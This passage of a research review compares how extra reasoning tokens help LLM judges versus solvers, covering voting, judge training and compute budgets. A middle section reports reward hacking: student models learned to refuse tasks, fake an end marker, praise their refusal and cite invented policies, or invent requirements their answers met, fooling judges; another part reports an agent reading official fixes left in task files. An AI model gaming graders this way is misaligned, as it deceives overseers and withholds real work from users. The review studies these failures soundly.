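| Thinking on, 5 votes | 0.296 | 0.165 | 0.484 | 0.302 |
| Thinking on, 7 votes | 0.298 | 0.163 | 0.484 | 0.304 |
| Thinking on, 9 votes | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.480 | 0.293 |

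Switching thinking off lowered GLM-4.6's checklist score by a third but its pairwise score by only 6%. Qwen3-32B's checklist score fell by 11% and its pairwise score by 18%. Voting over several judgments then scored higher than a single judgment with thinking in every column. Five votes gave nearly all of the gain, and nine votes scored slightly lower than seven in every column.

Every vote in this experiment was a long judgment, so the experiment shows that voting can add to thinking, but not that voting can replace it. For GLM-4.6 on checklists, thinking added 0.138 and five votes added another 0.062, with about five times the output. In the pairwise format, five votes added more than thinking had for both models, but the differences are small and noise could account for some of them.

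These results also show that some random error remains after long reasoning. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found the same with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. The majority vote of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than the best single run did.

### Why averaging can work where voting fails

Mahdavi and colleagues found that when a judge had to pick the best of several mathematical proofs, averaging more judgments kept improving the choice up to about 32 per proof. But when GPT-5 at high effort judged 48 flawed proofs one at a time, it accepted seven, and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't solve the problem.

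To rank answers, a judge only has to favour the better one slightly more often, but to pass or fail a single answer by majority vote, it has to be right more than half the time on that answer. Suppose a judge accepts a sound proof in 28 of 32 runs and a flawed one in 20 of 32. Averaging the runs correctly ranks the sound proof first, but a majority vote accepts both. Averages of marks have the same advantage, which helps to explain why Lail and Markham saw much larger gains than Jayarao and colleagues did.

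Repeating a judgment is therefore a good use of tokens when the judge tends toward the right verdict but its scores are noisy or tied, and three to five runs usually bring most of the benefit. A judge that is usually wrong needs to judge differently, and on mathematics and code, longer reasoning can help it do so. On safety questions, taking three verdicts added only 0.3 points for Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge, which benefited far more from a written rubric than from thinking.

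## Does training a model to judge raise its return on thinking?

Most of the judges described so far are general-purpose models. Since 2025, several groups have trained models specifically to reason about verdicts. These judges are usually more accurate, but they don't necessarily gain more from each additional token of thinking.

Suppose a model judges 70% of pairs correctly with 500 reasoning tokens and 74% with 4,000. Training could change its budget curve in several ways:

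| Judge | 500 tokens | 4,000 tokens | Return on the extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| Trained, higher curve | 78% | 82% | 4 points |
| Trained, steeper curve | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| Trained, flatter curve | 82% | 82% | 0 points |

All three trained judges score 82% with the larger budget of 4,000 tokens, so testing only at that budget wouldn't show how they differ. Only the judge whose accuracy rises more steeply with budget gives a developer more reason than before training to pay for long reasoning.

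### How a judge learns to reason

Training starts from pairs of answers in which the better one is known, from human preferences, another model's labels or a checkable solution. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) used about 420,000 such pairs. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict, and earns +1 for choosing the better answer and −1 otherwise. It makes 16 attempts at each pair, and the training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

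advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 12 of the 16 verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.5. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When all 16 attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the pair. The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so the model has to discover which kinds of reasoning lead to right verdicts.

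Solvers can also learn this way, with a reward for reaching the known answer. A solver rarely guesses the answer to a hard problem, but a judge guessing between two answers earns the reward half the time, so its training also reinforces some bad reasoning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of judge training that gave the reward only when the verdict was right in both answer orders, so lucky guesses earned it less often. This change raised their 8B judge's accuracy on JudgeBench from 42.0% to 45.4%.

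Some developers train the model to imitate good judgments before starting reinforcement learning. For *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had stronger models such as o3 write justifications for the correct verdicts, then trained their judges on these. They prompted the judge to solve mathematics and coding problems itself before comparing the answers, and to write a rubric for ordinary chat.

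### Practice at solving and practice at judging

Whitehouse and colleagues started from two Llama models that DeepSeek had also used, so their results allow a comparison between the two kinds of training. They trained the models on 22,000 synthetic pairs, while DeepSeek trained its versions to imitate 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. PPE Correctness and RM-Bench are further sets of answer pairs, and RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors despite differences in style.

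| Model | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 54.7% | 69.5% | 54.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 8B, imitating R1 | 58.4% | 73.7% | 69.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama 8B, trained to judge | 59.2% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama 70B, original | 65.7% | 85.4% | 69.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 70B, imitating R1 | 71.1% | 86.9% | 80.8% | 46.0% |
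| Llama 70B, trained to judge | 72.9% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% |

Imitating R1 brought most of the improvement that judge training did on PPE Correctness and RM-Bench, but much less on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, the two models that imitated R1 got six and nine fewer pairs right than the original models, out of 350.

Judge training raised the 8B model's JudgeBench score by almost ten points, mostly because the model more often gave the same verdict in both orders of a pair. The score depends on this consistency, and the training data encouraged it by presenting every pair both ways. With each order scored separately, the model's average accuracy rose only from about 55% to 57%.

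The trained judges achieved these results with fairly short reasoning. For most of the 8B judges, reasoning length settled at around 500 tokens during training. Whitehouse and colleagues didn't test the finished judges under different token limits, so the results show higher accuracy at one length but not how accuracy changes with more reasoning.

A judge can reach high accuracy without written reasoning. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which outputs only a number, at 73.4% on JudgeBench. That model differs from the Llama judges in its base model and training data, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

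### Accuracy under a token limit

*Reward Reasoning Model* tested judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on RewardBench at different thinking budgets, cutting off the reasoning when it reached the limit. A judge that was cut off could continue reasoning in its final answer, which would make small budgets look better than they are. The 32B judge always needed fewer than 100 tokens to state its verdict once it had finished thinking, so the paper capped the final answer at 100 tokens for every budget.

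All three judges became more accurate as the limit rose. The study shows the accuracy at each budget only in a chart, and describes the improvement as consistent across sizes. This is good evidence that trained judges can use longer reasoning, but some of the rise probably comes from fewer interruptions. The 100-token cap on reaching a verdict could add to this effect, because the developers chose it by looking at finished reasoning, and a judge stopped mid-thought might need more.

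Chen and colleagues also tested limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, but they used the same limit in training as in each test. Their results therefore combine the effect of a larger budget with the effect of different training.

*Reward Reasoning Model* includes another control: DirectJudge models, trained from the same base models and data to give a verdict immediately. The table shows RewardBench accuracy without reasoning → with reasoning.

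| Category | 7B judges | 32B judges |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% → 87.7% | 96.1% → 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 69.7% → 70.4% | 85.1% → 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% → 80.7% | 89.5% → 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% → 90.0% | 90.9% → 98.3% |
| Average | 80.2% → 82.2% | 90.4% → 91.2% |

In mathematics and code, reasoning cut the 7B judge's errors by half and the 32B judge's by about four-fifths. In other areas it helped little and sometimes hurt, so the average gains were only 2.0 and 0.8 points, respectively. Qwen3-4B, which had no special training, gained about ten points on the same benchmark when Jayarao and colleagues turned on its reasoning. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that direct training can teach a judge much of what it would otherwise have to work out in writing.

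Judge training also changed how the 32B model reasoned. The share of its responses containing phrases associated with rechecking rose from 53% to 63%, while the share containing phrases associated with breaking a problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. These counts rely on keywords such as "wait", so they are only a rough guide.

### One long chain against sixteen short ones

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared long reasoning with repeated short judgments in *Think-RM*, using Llama-3.1-8B and about 6,000 human-labelled pairs. They had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judge each pair ten times. They trained one judge to imitate the longest attempt that reached the right verdict, then refined it with reinforcement learning. They trained another judge on the much shorter explanations that QwQ-32B gave after its private reasoning, and took a majority vote over 16 of that judge's judgments.

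| Judge | RewardBench | Tokens | RM-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short explanation, one judgment | 78.26% | 453 | 67.51% | 401 |
| Short explanation, 16 votes | 79.28% | 6,767 | 68.55% | 6,341 |
| Long reasoning, imitation only | 85.44% | 2,267 | 75.19% | 3,229 |
| Long reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 86.35% | 1,423 | 75.06% | 1,799 |

The final long-reasoning judge beat the 16 votes in the table by about seven points on each benchmark, using less than a third of the tokens. Its largest leads were in RewardBench's Chat Hard category, where it scored 77.85% against 63.71%, and in RM-Bench's mathematics, where it scored 72.25% against 60.42%. In RM-Bench's code, it led by little more than a point. A third judge, trained on human-written explanations, scored 81.81% on RewardBench with 16 votes, which was better than the 16 votes in the table but still 4.5 points behind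 the long-reasoning judge.

Long reasoning helped much less on material like the training data, where the judge trained on human explanations scored 80.97% with 98 tokens and the long-reasoning judge scored 81.53% with 1,019. The long-reasoning judge's advantage also shrank when the judges graded the strength of a preference instead of just naming the better answer. With 16 votes, that advantage was about four points on RewardBench and three on RM-Bench.

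This experiment compares judges with different training, so it can't show how much one judge would gain from a larger budget. The last two rows are more relevant to the question. Reinforcement learning cut the judge's token use by 37% on RewardBench and 44% on RM-Bench, while accuracy barely changed. That would raise its accuracy at small budgets and could leave less to gain at large ones.

### Training for length

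Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding longer reasoning directly in *JudgeLRM*, adding a small bonus for reasoning longer than 120 tokens and a penalty for reaching the maximum length. The 7B judge still agreed with human labels on 78.28% of items, but its F1 score, which also reflects how its errors are distributed across the possible verdicts, dropped from 75.05 to 71.34. This is evidence against rewarding length for its own sake, but a 120-token threshold is too low to tell us much about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

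Training on long examples has produced mixed results. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama judge on 1,000 examples of reasoning before any reinforcement learning. The judge scored 75.4% on RewardBench with randomly chosen examples and 74.2% with the longest ones. Hong and colleagues found that training on long examples worked better than on short ones on every benchmark they used.

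The results probably differ because the two teams chose their examples differently. Huang and colleagues selected the longest examples across all questions, which left them with a lot of mathematics and code. Hong and colleagues selected the longest successful attempt at each question, so the mix of questions stayed the same. Training toward shorter reasoning can also reduce accuracy, as it did when Zhuang and colleagues applied a tight length penalty to their 4B model.

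### Judges that train other models

Developers often want a judge to train another model, and a judge's better benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the model it trains will be better. When Hong and colleagues trained models with their judges, those trained with long-reasoning judges and those trained with short-explanation judges each won about 32% of comparisons after a correction for answer length. The two kinds of judge were about equally accurate on preferences from the data used to train these models, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the data's fairly easy prompts.

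In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b at high effort as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They used the rewards from these judges to train three small models, the students, and then had the reference judge score the students' answers.

Liu and colleagues varied the effort by training three versions of a Qwen3-8B judge on the reference judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. Agreement in the table is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect.

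| Judge | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the reference judge | Students' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Most affected by reward hacking of the three |
| Qwen3-8B, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Better, but below high effort on average |
| Qwen3-8B, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0 | 87.8 | Collapsed by the end |
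| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0 | 89.7 | Collapsed by the end |

The collapses are examples of reward hacking, in which a student learns to earn higher scores from the judge that trains it without getting better at the task. Students trained by judges without reasoning earned nearly perfect scores from those judges while their scores from the reference judge fell. A larger judge only delayed this. With high-effort judges, both scores rose.

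However, the students had earned those high scores by deceiving the reference judge as well. Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B student trained by a 4B reasoning judge and found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, the student refused, inserted a marker suggesting that its response had ended, praised its own refusal and quoted an invented policy against writing essays. The reference judge treated the policy as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions to target the trick, but it still worked.

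The student's strategy also worked on a different judge. In Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the student's answers with a baseline model's. The student scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama student, trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. This second student added requirements that its own answer happened to meet, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had set them.

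More effort therefore improved the students only according to a judge they could fool. High-effort judges may have copied the reference judge closely enough to share its weaknesses, so tricks the students learned on one also worked on the other. Consistent with this explanation, the students' scores from the reference judge collapsed again when Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them the reference judge's reasoning.

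### Why benchmark accuracy misses this

A benchmark contains a fixed set of answers, written by models that weren't trying to exploit the judge being tested. A student in training keeps producing new answers, and the reward steers it towards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a trick that fools the judge appears in one ordinary answer in 10,000. It would lower benchmark accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. But Liu and colleagues' students wrote at least 1,024 answers per step for up to 1,200 steps. Over 1,200 steps, a student would produce the trick by chance more than 100 times, and each time it fooled the judge, the reward would make it more common.

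The agreement scores in the experiment missed the problem in this way. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the reference judge more than a 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 versus 85.9), yet only the 4B judge's students kept their high scores from the reference judge. The agreement scores also couldn't reveal the deception, because the reference judge supplied the labels. Even if the test had included the deceptive answers, a judge fooled by them would have been marked correct.

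### A higher curve or a steeper one?

Liu and colleagues also provide a before-and-after comparison of reasoning in one model, Qwen3-8B. They tested it on pairs of answers, using the reference judge's choices as the labels.

| Qwen3-8B | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 79.8% | 85.0% | 5.2 points | 26% |
| After judge training | 90.0% | 94.8% | 4.8 points | 48% |

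Training raised accuracy by about ten points both with and without reasoning, so the number of points gained from reasoning was almost unchanged. However, the share of errors that reasoning removed nearly doubled. The gain in points matters more to a developer with 1,000 pairs to judge, because reasoning corrects a net of about 50 verdicts with or without training, while the share of errors removed matters more to someone who needs a very reliable judge. When the judges scored answers one at a time, fine-tuning made the gap between judging with and without reasoning much smaller.

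By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' *CAMEL* judge gained more from reflection, on average, than the original Qwen3-14B did. But its training improved only the verdict after reflection, whereas Liu and colleagues trained separate judges for the two modes. Training the quick verdict less than the slow one will make the gain from thinking look larger.

Training could also reduce the return on thinking. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a trade-off in reinforcement learning with a fixed budget, in which models become more accurate within the budget but scale less well with test-time compute. A judge trained to do well within 4,000 tokens might likewise gain less from 16,000.

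On balance, the evidence suggests that training makes a judge more accurate across thinking budgets rather than increasing how much it gains from more thinking, except perhaps in mathematics and code, where trained judges still gain a great deal from reasoning. The evidence is weak because most of it only compares reasoning with no reasoning and doesn't show the effect of intermediate or larger budgets.

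A direct test would run the same model before and after judge training, on the same pairs and at several token limits, and record how many tokens it wrote and how often the limit cut it off. Another version, trained on the same training pairs to answer immediately, would show how much of the improvement depends on reasoning. Of the studies described here, *Reward Reasoning Model* comes closest, with curves for the trained judges and a control without reasoning, but it has no curves for the same models before judge training. JudgeBench would suit the test better than RewardBench, where the 32B judge already scores 98.3% in the Reasoning category and has almost no room to show a steeper curve.

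## How do the gains in judging compare with the gains in solving?

Solvers' scores often follow a log-linear curve, on which every doubling of reasoning tokens adds about the same number of points. A solver might score 40% with 1,000 tokens, 50% with 2,000 and 60% with 4,000. Each extra point takes more tokens than the one before, but scores on such a curve keep rising, while many judges' scores plateau.

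### How solving improves with more reasoning

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model from ByteDance, and tested it on 456 hard competitive programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. As training went on, the model reasoned for longer, and its accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the average token count.

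But each point on that line is a different version of the model. Training both improved the model and lengthened its reasoning, so the line doesn't show how much any one version would gain from a larger budget.

Experiments that keep the model fixed show similar curves. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a 32B model attempted the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with its reasoning cut off at limits from 0 to 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the limit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports "log-linear returns on most tasks" across its three effort levels.

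*CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning by requiring the model to recover a sequence of six events exactly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59.5% at low effort with 472 reasoning tokens, 67.0% at medium with 1,218, and 73.0% at high with 3,287. Each step up in effort multiplied the tokens by about 2.6 and added 6 to 7.5 points.

Small test sets make such curves look much rougher. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. The budget was a minimum, enforced by adding "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop thinking too early. The model scored 23% without thinking, 63% with at least 6,000 tokens, 53% with at least 10,000 and 73% with at least 20,000. The overall rise is large enough to trust, but the dip at 10,000 tokens is a difference of only three problems.

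### Where solving levels off

On easier problems, a solver may need very little thinking. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model with budgets from 256 to 4,096 thinking tokens, on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On both sets, the smallest budget was enough for the model to reach 95% of the accuracy it had without a thinking limit.

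This probably understates how much reasoning the model needed. The software closed the thinking block at the limit, but the model could keep working in its visible answer, up to 10,000 tokens in total. The scores are also odd, because without a thinking limit the model scored 62.5% on MATH-500 and 59.5% on past AIME problems, which are much harder. The scoring program used text patterns to find answers and may have missed correct ones that weren't plain numbers. For MATH-500, the confidence interval for the sufficient budget ran from 256 to 4,096 tokens, the whole range tested.

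In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that Qwen3-4B's score on the same benchmark, MATH-500, rose steeply, from 59.0% to 76.0%, when the token limit for its first attempt doubled from 4,096 to 8,192. Many of the failures under the lower limit were attempts cut off before they finished. The point at which scores saturate on a set of problems therefore depends on how much the model tends to write and on what it can still do once it reaches the limit.

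Oladri and colleagues found no sufficient budget for their solver on the AIME problems. With up to 10,000 tokens, it finished reasoning on 56.5% of the problems and got 96.5% of those right. It got 11.5% of the problems it didn't finish right. Models of this type often fall into repetitive loops, which a larger budget would only prolong.

Solvers can also do worse at higher effort. In *CaveBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash improved from 14.0% at low effort to 20.5% at medium, then fell to 6.0% at high, where it wrote only 9% more reasoning tokens. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data tasks, found that every GPT-6 and Claude model improved with each increase in effort, gaining 1.9 to 11.5 points from high to extra-high. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max, however, did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

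Part of a solver's gain may come from finding the answer rather than from better reasoning. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol worked on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks whose files sometimes contained the official fix. The agent read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the old project history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A judge that sees only a question and two answers can't look up the solution this way, so comparing its scores with agents' scores can make judging look worse than it is.

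Like judges, solvers begin to fail some items when they begin to get others right. Sun and colleagues gave a model called Inkling four attempts at each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At medium effort, it solved 21 questions that it had failed in all four attempts at low effort, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at low effort.

### Practice at judging before practice at solving

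Judging and solving overlap enough that training in one can improve the other. Before teaching their model to write contest programs, Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained a version of it to judge them. As in other judge training, it earned a reward for each correct verdict. It trained on about 160,000 programs from earlier runs, which the researchers had labelled by running them against tests.

Before training, the model already recognized about 96% of correct programs but accepted too many faulty ones, so only 78% of the programs it accepted were correct. Training raised that share to 89%, and by the end the model was writing about 10,000 tokens per verdict. *Solve-Detect-Verify*, an earlier study (2025), reports that verifiers that skip their thinking also accept too many faulty solutions.

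The researchers then trained this verifier as a solver. With about 70,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved about 38% of the test problems, compared with 33% for a model that had gone straight to solver training, a difference of about 23 problems. Even before solver training, the verifier got 26% right on a single attempt, compared with 20% for the model it started from.

With 256 attempts per problem, though, both of these earlier models solved between 57% and 59% of the problems. Learning to judge had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but had helped it solve few new ones. It raised the solver's curve at every budget, much as judge training raised judges' curves.

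The experiment does not control for the extra training. The warm-started model went through an additional stage, in which it also read many correct programs. The extra training or the exposure to correct programs could have helped the model without improving its judgment.

### One model in both roles

A direct comparison would give one model the same series of thinking budgets on the same problems, once to solve them and once to judge other models' answers. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest evidence comes from gpt-oss-120b, which researchers have tested at different effort levels in both roles, though on different material.

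The table combines solving scores from OpenAI with judging scores from three separate studies. The rows for solving, step marking and test coverage compare low with high effort, but Grayzel used settings labelled minimal and extra-high for the proofs.

| Task for gpt-oss-120b | Lower → higher effort | Corrected for guessing | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving AIME 2025 | 50.4% → 92.5% | 0.50 → 0.92 | 85% |
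| Solving GPQA Diamond | 67.1% → 80.1% | 0.56 → 0.73 | 40% |
| Solving MMLU (general exam questions) | 85.9% → 90.0% | 0.81 → 0.87 | 29% |
| Solving Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% → 14.9% | Not calculated | 10% |
| Judging whole proofs, with a reference | 72% → 84% | 0.11 → 0.49 | 43% |
| Judging steps of olympiad solutions | 61.5 → 74.6 (balanced F1) | Not valid | 34% of the distance to 100 |
| Judging the coverage of software tests | Error 14.0 → 15.8 | Not valid | None; error grew by 13% |

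AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right. GPQA and MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets 25% right. For the proofs, the baseline is again 68.5%, the score a judge would get by failing every proof. The correction doesn't apply to balanced F1 or to an average error, because neither is a share of items judged correctly. Humanity's Last Exam mixes question formats, so it has no single guessing score.

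Whether judging gains less than solving depends on which rows one compares. The proof judge's error rate fell by half as large a percentage as the AIME solver's, but by a larger percentage than the MMLU solver's. On the corrected scores, the proof judge gained 0.38, close to the AIME solver's 0.42 and more than twice the GPQA solver's 0.17.

AIME and the olympiad solutions are the closest match in subject, and there the solver gained much more than the step marker. But the AIME solver needs only a correct final number, while the step marker has to find every faulty step in a long argument, usually a proof. OpenAI also trained the model to solve mathematics problems, and the AIME scores may partly reflect how closely the test resembles that training.

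The last row comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), in which models scored how thoroughly software tests covered what they should. More effort increased the errors of both gpt-oss models. Results for OpenAI's commercial models varied. GPT-5 was 1.5 points more accurate at high effort than at low, while the error of its smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, rose from 9.7 to 17.0.

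Gains in solving can also stall when the task has no single answer to work out. On HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health, gpt-oss-120b improved only from 53.0 to 57.6 between low and high effort. On the part that several doctors had validated, its score fell slightly, from 90.6 to 89.9. How much extra thinking helps may depend more on whether a task requires calculation or weighing things up than on whether it involves solving or judging.

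The table supports only limited conclusions. The judging studies give no token counts for this model, so nobody can calculate its gain per token as a judge. The effort labels may not match either, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss for three levels (low, medium and high), and it is unclear what Grayzel's "minimal" and "extra-high" settings sent to the model. Each row also uses different questions, so a difference between rows could come from how hard the questions are.

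### Writing database queries and checking them

*When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) tested one small reasoning model as both solver and judge on the same 400 questions. The task was to translate an English question, such as which countries the singers over 20 come from, into a SQL database query. The model was a 1.5B version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason. As a judge, it scored candidate queries one at a time.

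Anjum varied the judge's token limit.

| Token limit | Outputs with no verdict | Pairwise accuracy | Questions where the top-ranked query was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94.3% | 2.0% | 53.75% |
| 400 | 50.8% | 32.0% | 55.00% |
| 512 | 23.6% | 51.3% | 56.50% |
| 700 | 8.9% | 55.3% | 55.75% |
| 1,024 | 6.1% | 56.2% | 55.75% |
| 2,048 | 5.9% | 56.0% | 55.50% |

Most of the apparent steep rise in pairwise accuracy up to about 700 tokens comes from fewer interrupted judgments. When the judge gave no verdict on either query in a pair, both queries received the same default score and the tie counted as an error, so accuracy could fall to 2%.

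The last column better shows how useful the judge is. With 256 tokens, the judge almost never reached a verdict, so the ranking was largely arbitrary, yet the top query was still correct for 53.75% of the questions. The best result at any limit was 56.5%, only 11 more questions out of 400. Beyond 1,024 tokens, the judge repeated itself more and became no more accurate.

As a solver, the same model produced a correct query 7.2% of the time. TinyLlama, a smaller model without special reasoning training, did so 11.3% of the time. Anjum concludes that generating is harder than discriminating for reasoning models, the reverse of what earlier studies found for ordinary language models.

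The two scores are much closer after correcting for guessing. Guessing gets about half of the pairs right and almost no queries, so the model's 56.2% as a judge corrects to about 0.12, against 0.07 as a solver. The solver may also have had very few tokens for thinking. Anjum reports a generation limit of 300 tokens, and the judge failed on 94% of its outputs when it had 256 tokens. If the limit applied to this model, the low score is weak evidence of how well it can write queries.

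Anjum never varied the solver's budget, so the experiment has no solving curve to compare with its judging curve. The flat judging curve is useful evidence about one very small model, which was close to guessing throughout.

### Dividing one budget between solving and checking

Other researchers treat judging as an expense. A developer with a fixed amount of computation can have a model write more solutions and take the most common answer, or write fewer and check each one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared these options with a simple cost formula:

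C = S × (1 + λV)

Here S is the number of solutions, V is the number of times the model checks each solution, and λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Compute is measured in units of one solution. Voting uses no checks, so V is 0 and the total compute is S.

In their main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote solutions of up to 1,024 tokens to competition mathematics problems, and a version trained to verify wrote checks of up to 2,048. That makes λ equal to 2. A budget of 144 then buys any of these:

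| Solutions | Checks per solution | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0 | 144 × 1 = 144 |
| 48 | 1 | 48 × 3 = 144 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 × 9 = 144 |

Earlier comparisons gave voting and checking the same number of solutions, which made checking seem to need little computation. With 32 checks per solution, the verifier needed only a quarter as many solutions to match voting, but each checked solution took as much computation as 65 unchecked ones. At equal computation, voting did better at small budgets. Checking needed about eight times as much computation as voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, which is at most about five of the 128 test problems.

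The pattern was similar for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. On AIME 2025, checking needed four times the computation to match voting and 16 times to gain 2.5%. Checking helped most on hard problems. On AIME 2024, it nearly doubled the 8B model's accuracy, but it took 256 times the computation.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing budget, C. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39. Suppose the best use of a budget of 144 is 16 solutions with four checks each. With ten times the budget, the number of solutions should grow by a factor of 10^0.57, or 3.7, and the number of checks per solution by 10^0.39, or 2.5, giving about 59 solutions with ten checks each. This plan uses 59 × 21 = 1,239, somewhat less than the available 1,440, because the exponents are approximate.

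Extra checking becomes a better use of tokens when verdicts are short compared with solutions. In Zhang, Guo and colleagues' programming system, a solution took roughly 60,000 tokens and a verdict roughly 10,000, so λ was about one-sixth. At that ratio, going from one verdict per program to eight doubles the total tokens used. If λ were 2, it would multiply them by more than five. With eight programs per problem, the eight verdicts raised accuracy from about 43% to 48%.

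The baseline matters as well. In *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini answered questions about financial reports, either in a single call or through a search that included planning and verification. With 1,000 tokens, the single call scored 18% and the search scored almost nothing, because planning left no room for an answer. From 1,500 tokens up, the search did better, with about 44% against 40% at the largest budgets. This crossover comes much earlier than Singhi and colleagues', but the search was compared with a single answer, not a vote.

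### Cheap scores and second calls

A judge that doesn't write out its reasoning uses far less compute than one that does. Montgomery and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to read a solution and output a single score, and compared it with Heimdall, a 32B verifier that reasons in writing. Solving an AIME 2025 problem 32 times took about 2.0 × 10^16 arithmetic operations. Scoring all 32 solutions with the small model added 2% to that, while having Heimdall check each solution once added more than 150%.

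The small judge's scores were useful for weighting a vote but not for replacing it. Choosing the solution with the highest score gave 60.8% accuracy, less than the 66.6% from a plain vote. A weighted vote, which adds up the judge's scores for all the solutions that reach the same answer, gave 68.8%.

This weighted approach and a close variant beat written verification at budgets up to 2.2 × 10^16 operations. By the operation counts above, that is enough for about 34 scored solutions, or for eight or nine solutions that Heimdall checks twice each. Much of the advantage at small budgets comes from making four times as many attempts. The two verifiers also differ in size and training, so the result doesn't show that a model judges better without reasoning.

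Dip and colleagues asked whether a solver should spend extra tokens on a second call or on a longer first attempt. In the second call, Qwen3-4B tested its own answer in at least two ways, for example by substituting it back into the problem, and changed the answer if a test failed. A small trained model, the gate, could decide when to make that call. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem | Right answers spoiled, as a share of all problems |
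|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit 4,096 | 59.0% | 4,313 | None |
| Always check in a second call | 75.5% | 8,125 | 2.2% |
| Check when the gate advises it | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% |
| One attempt, limit 8,192 | 76.0% | 5,124 | None |

The longer first attempt was about as accurate as either form of checking and used 28% fewer tokens than the form with the lower token count. The second call probably served mostly to finish interrupted work. The researchers separate interrupted attempts from finished ones on GSM8K, and those results fit this explanation. Checking raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6% on the 38 attempts that had hit the limit, but lowered it from 95.7% to 94.6% on the 1,281 that had finished.

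On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, checking every answer with a second call lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. The check changed right answers to wrong ones on 5.9% of the questions, so it can have corrected wrong answers on only about 1.8%.

Judging without thinking can still improve accuracy if the model retries the answers it rejects. Iacobacci and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge its own AIME 2024 answers with thinking off and try again if it rejected one. With at least 4,000 thinking tokens per attempt, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 66.7%. A single attempt with at least 8,000 tokens scored 56.7%. The difference between retrying and the longer single attempt is three problems out of 30, which is too few to rely on.

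### What a solver gets from a better judge

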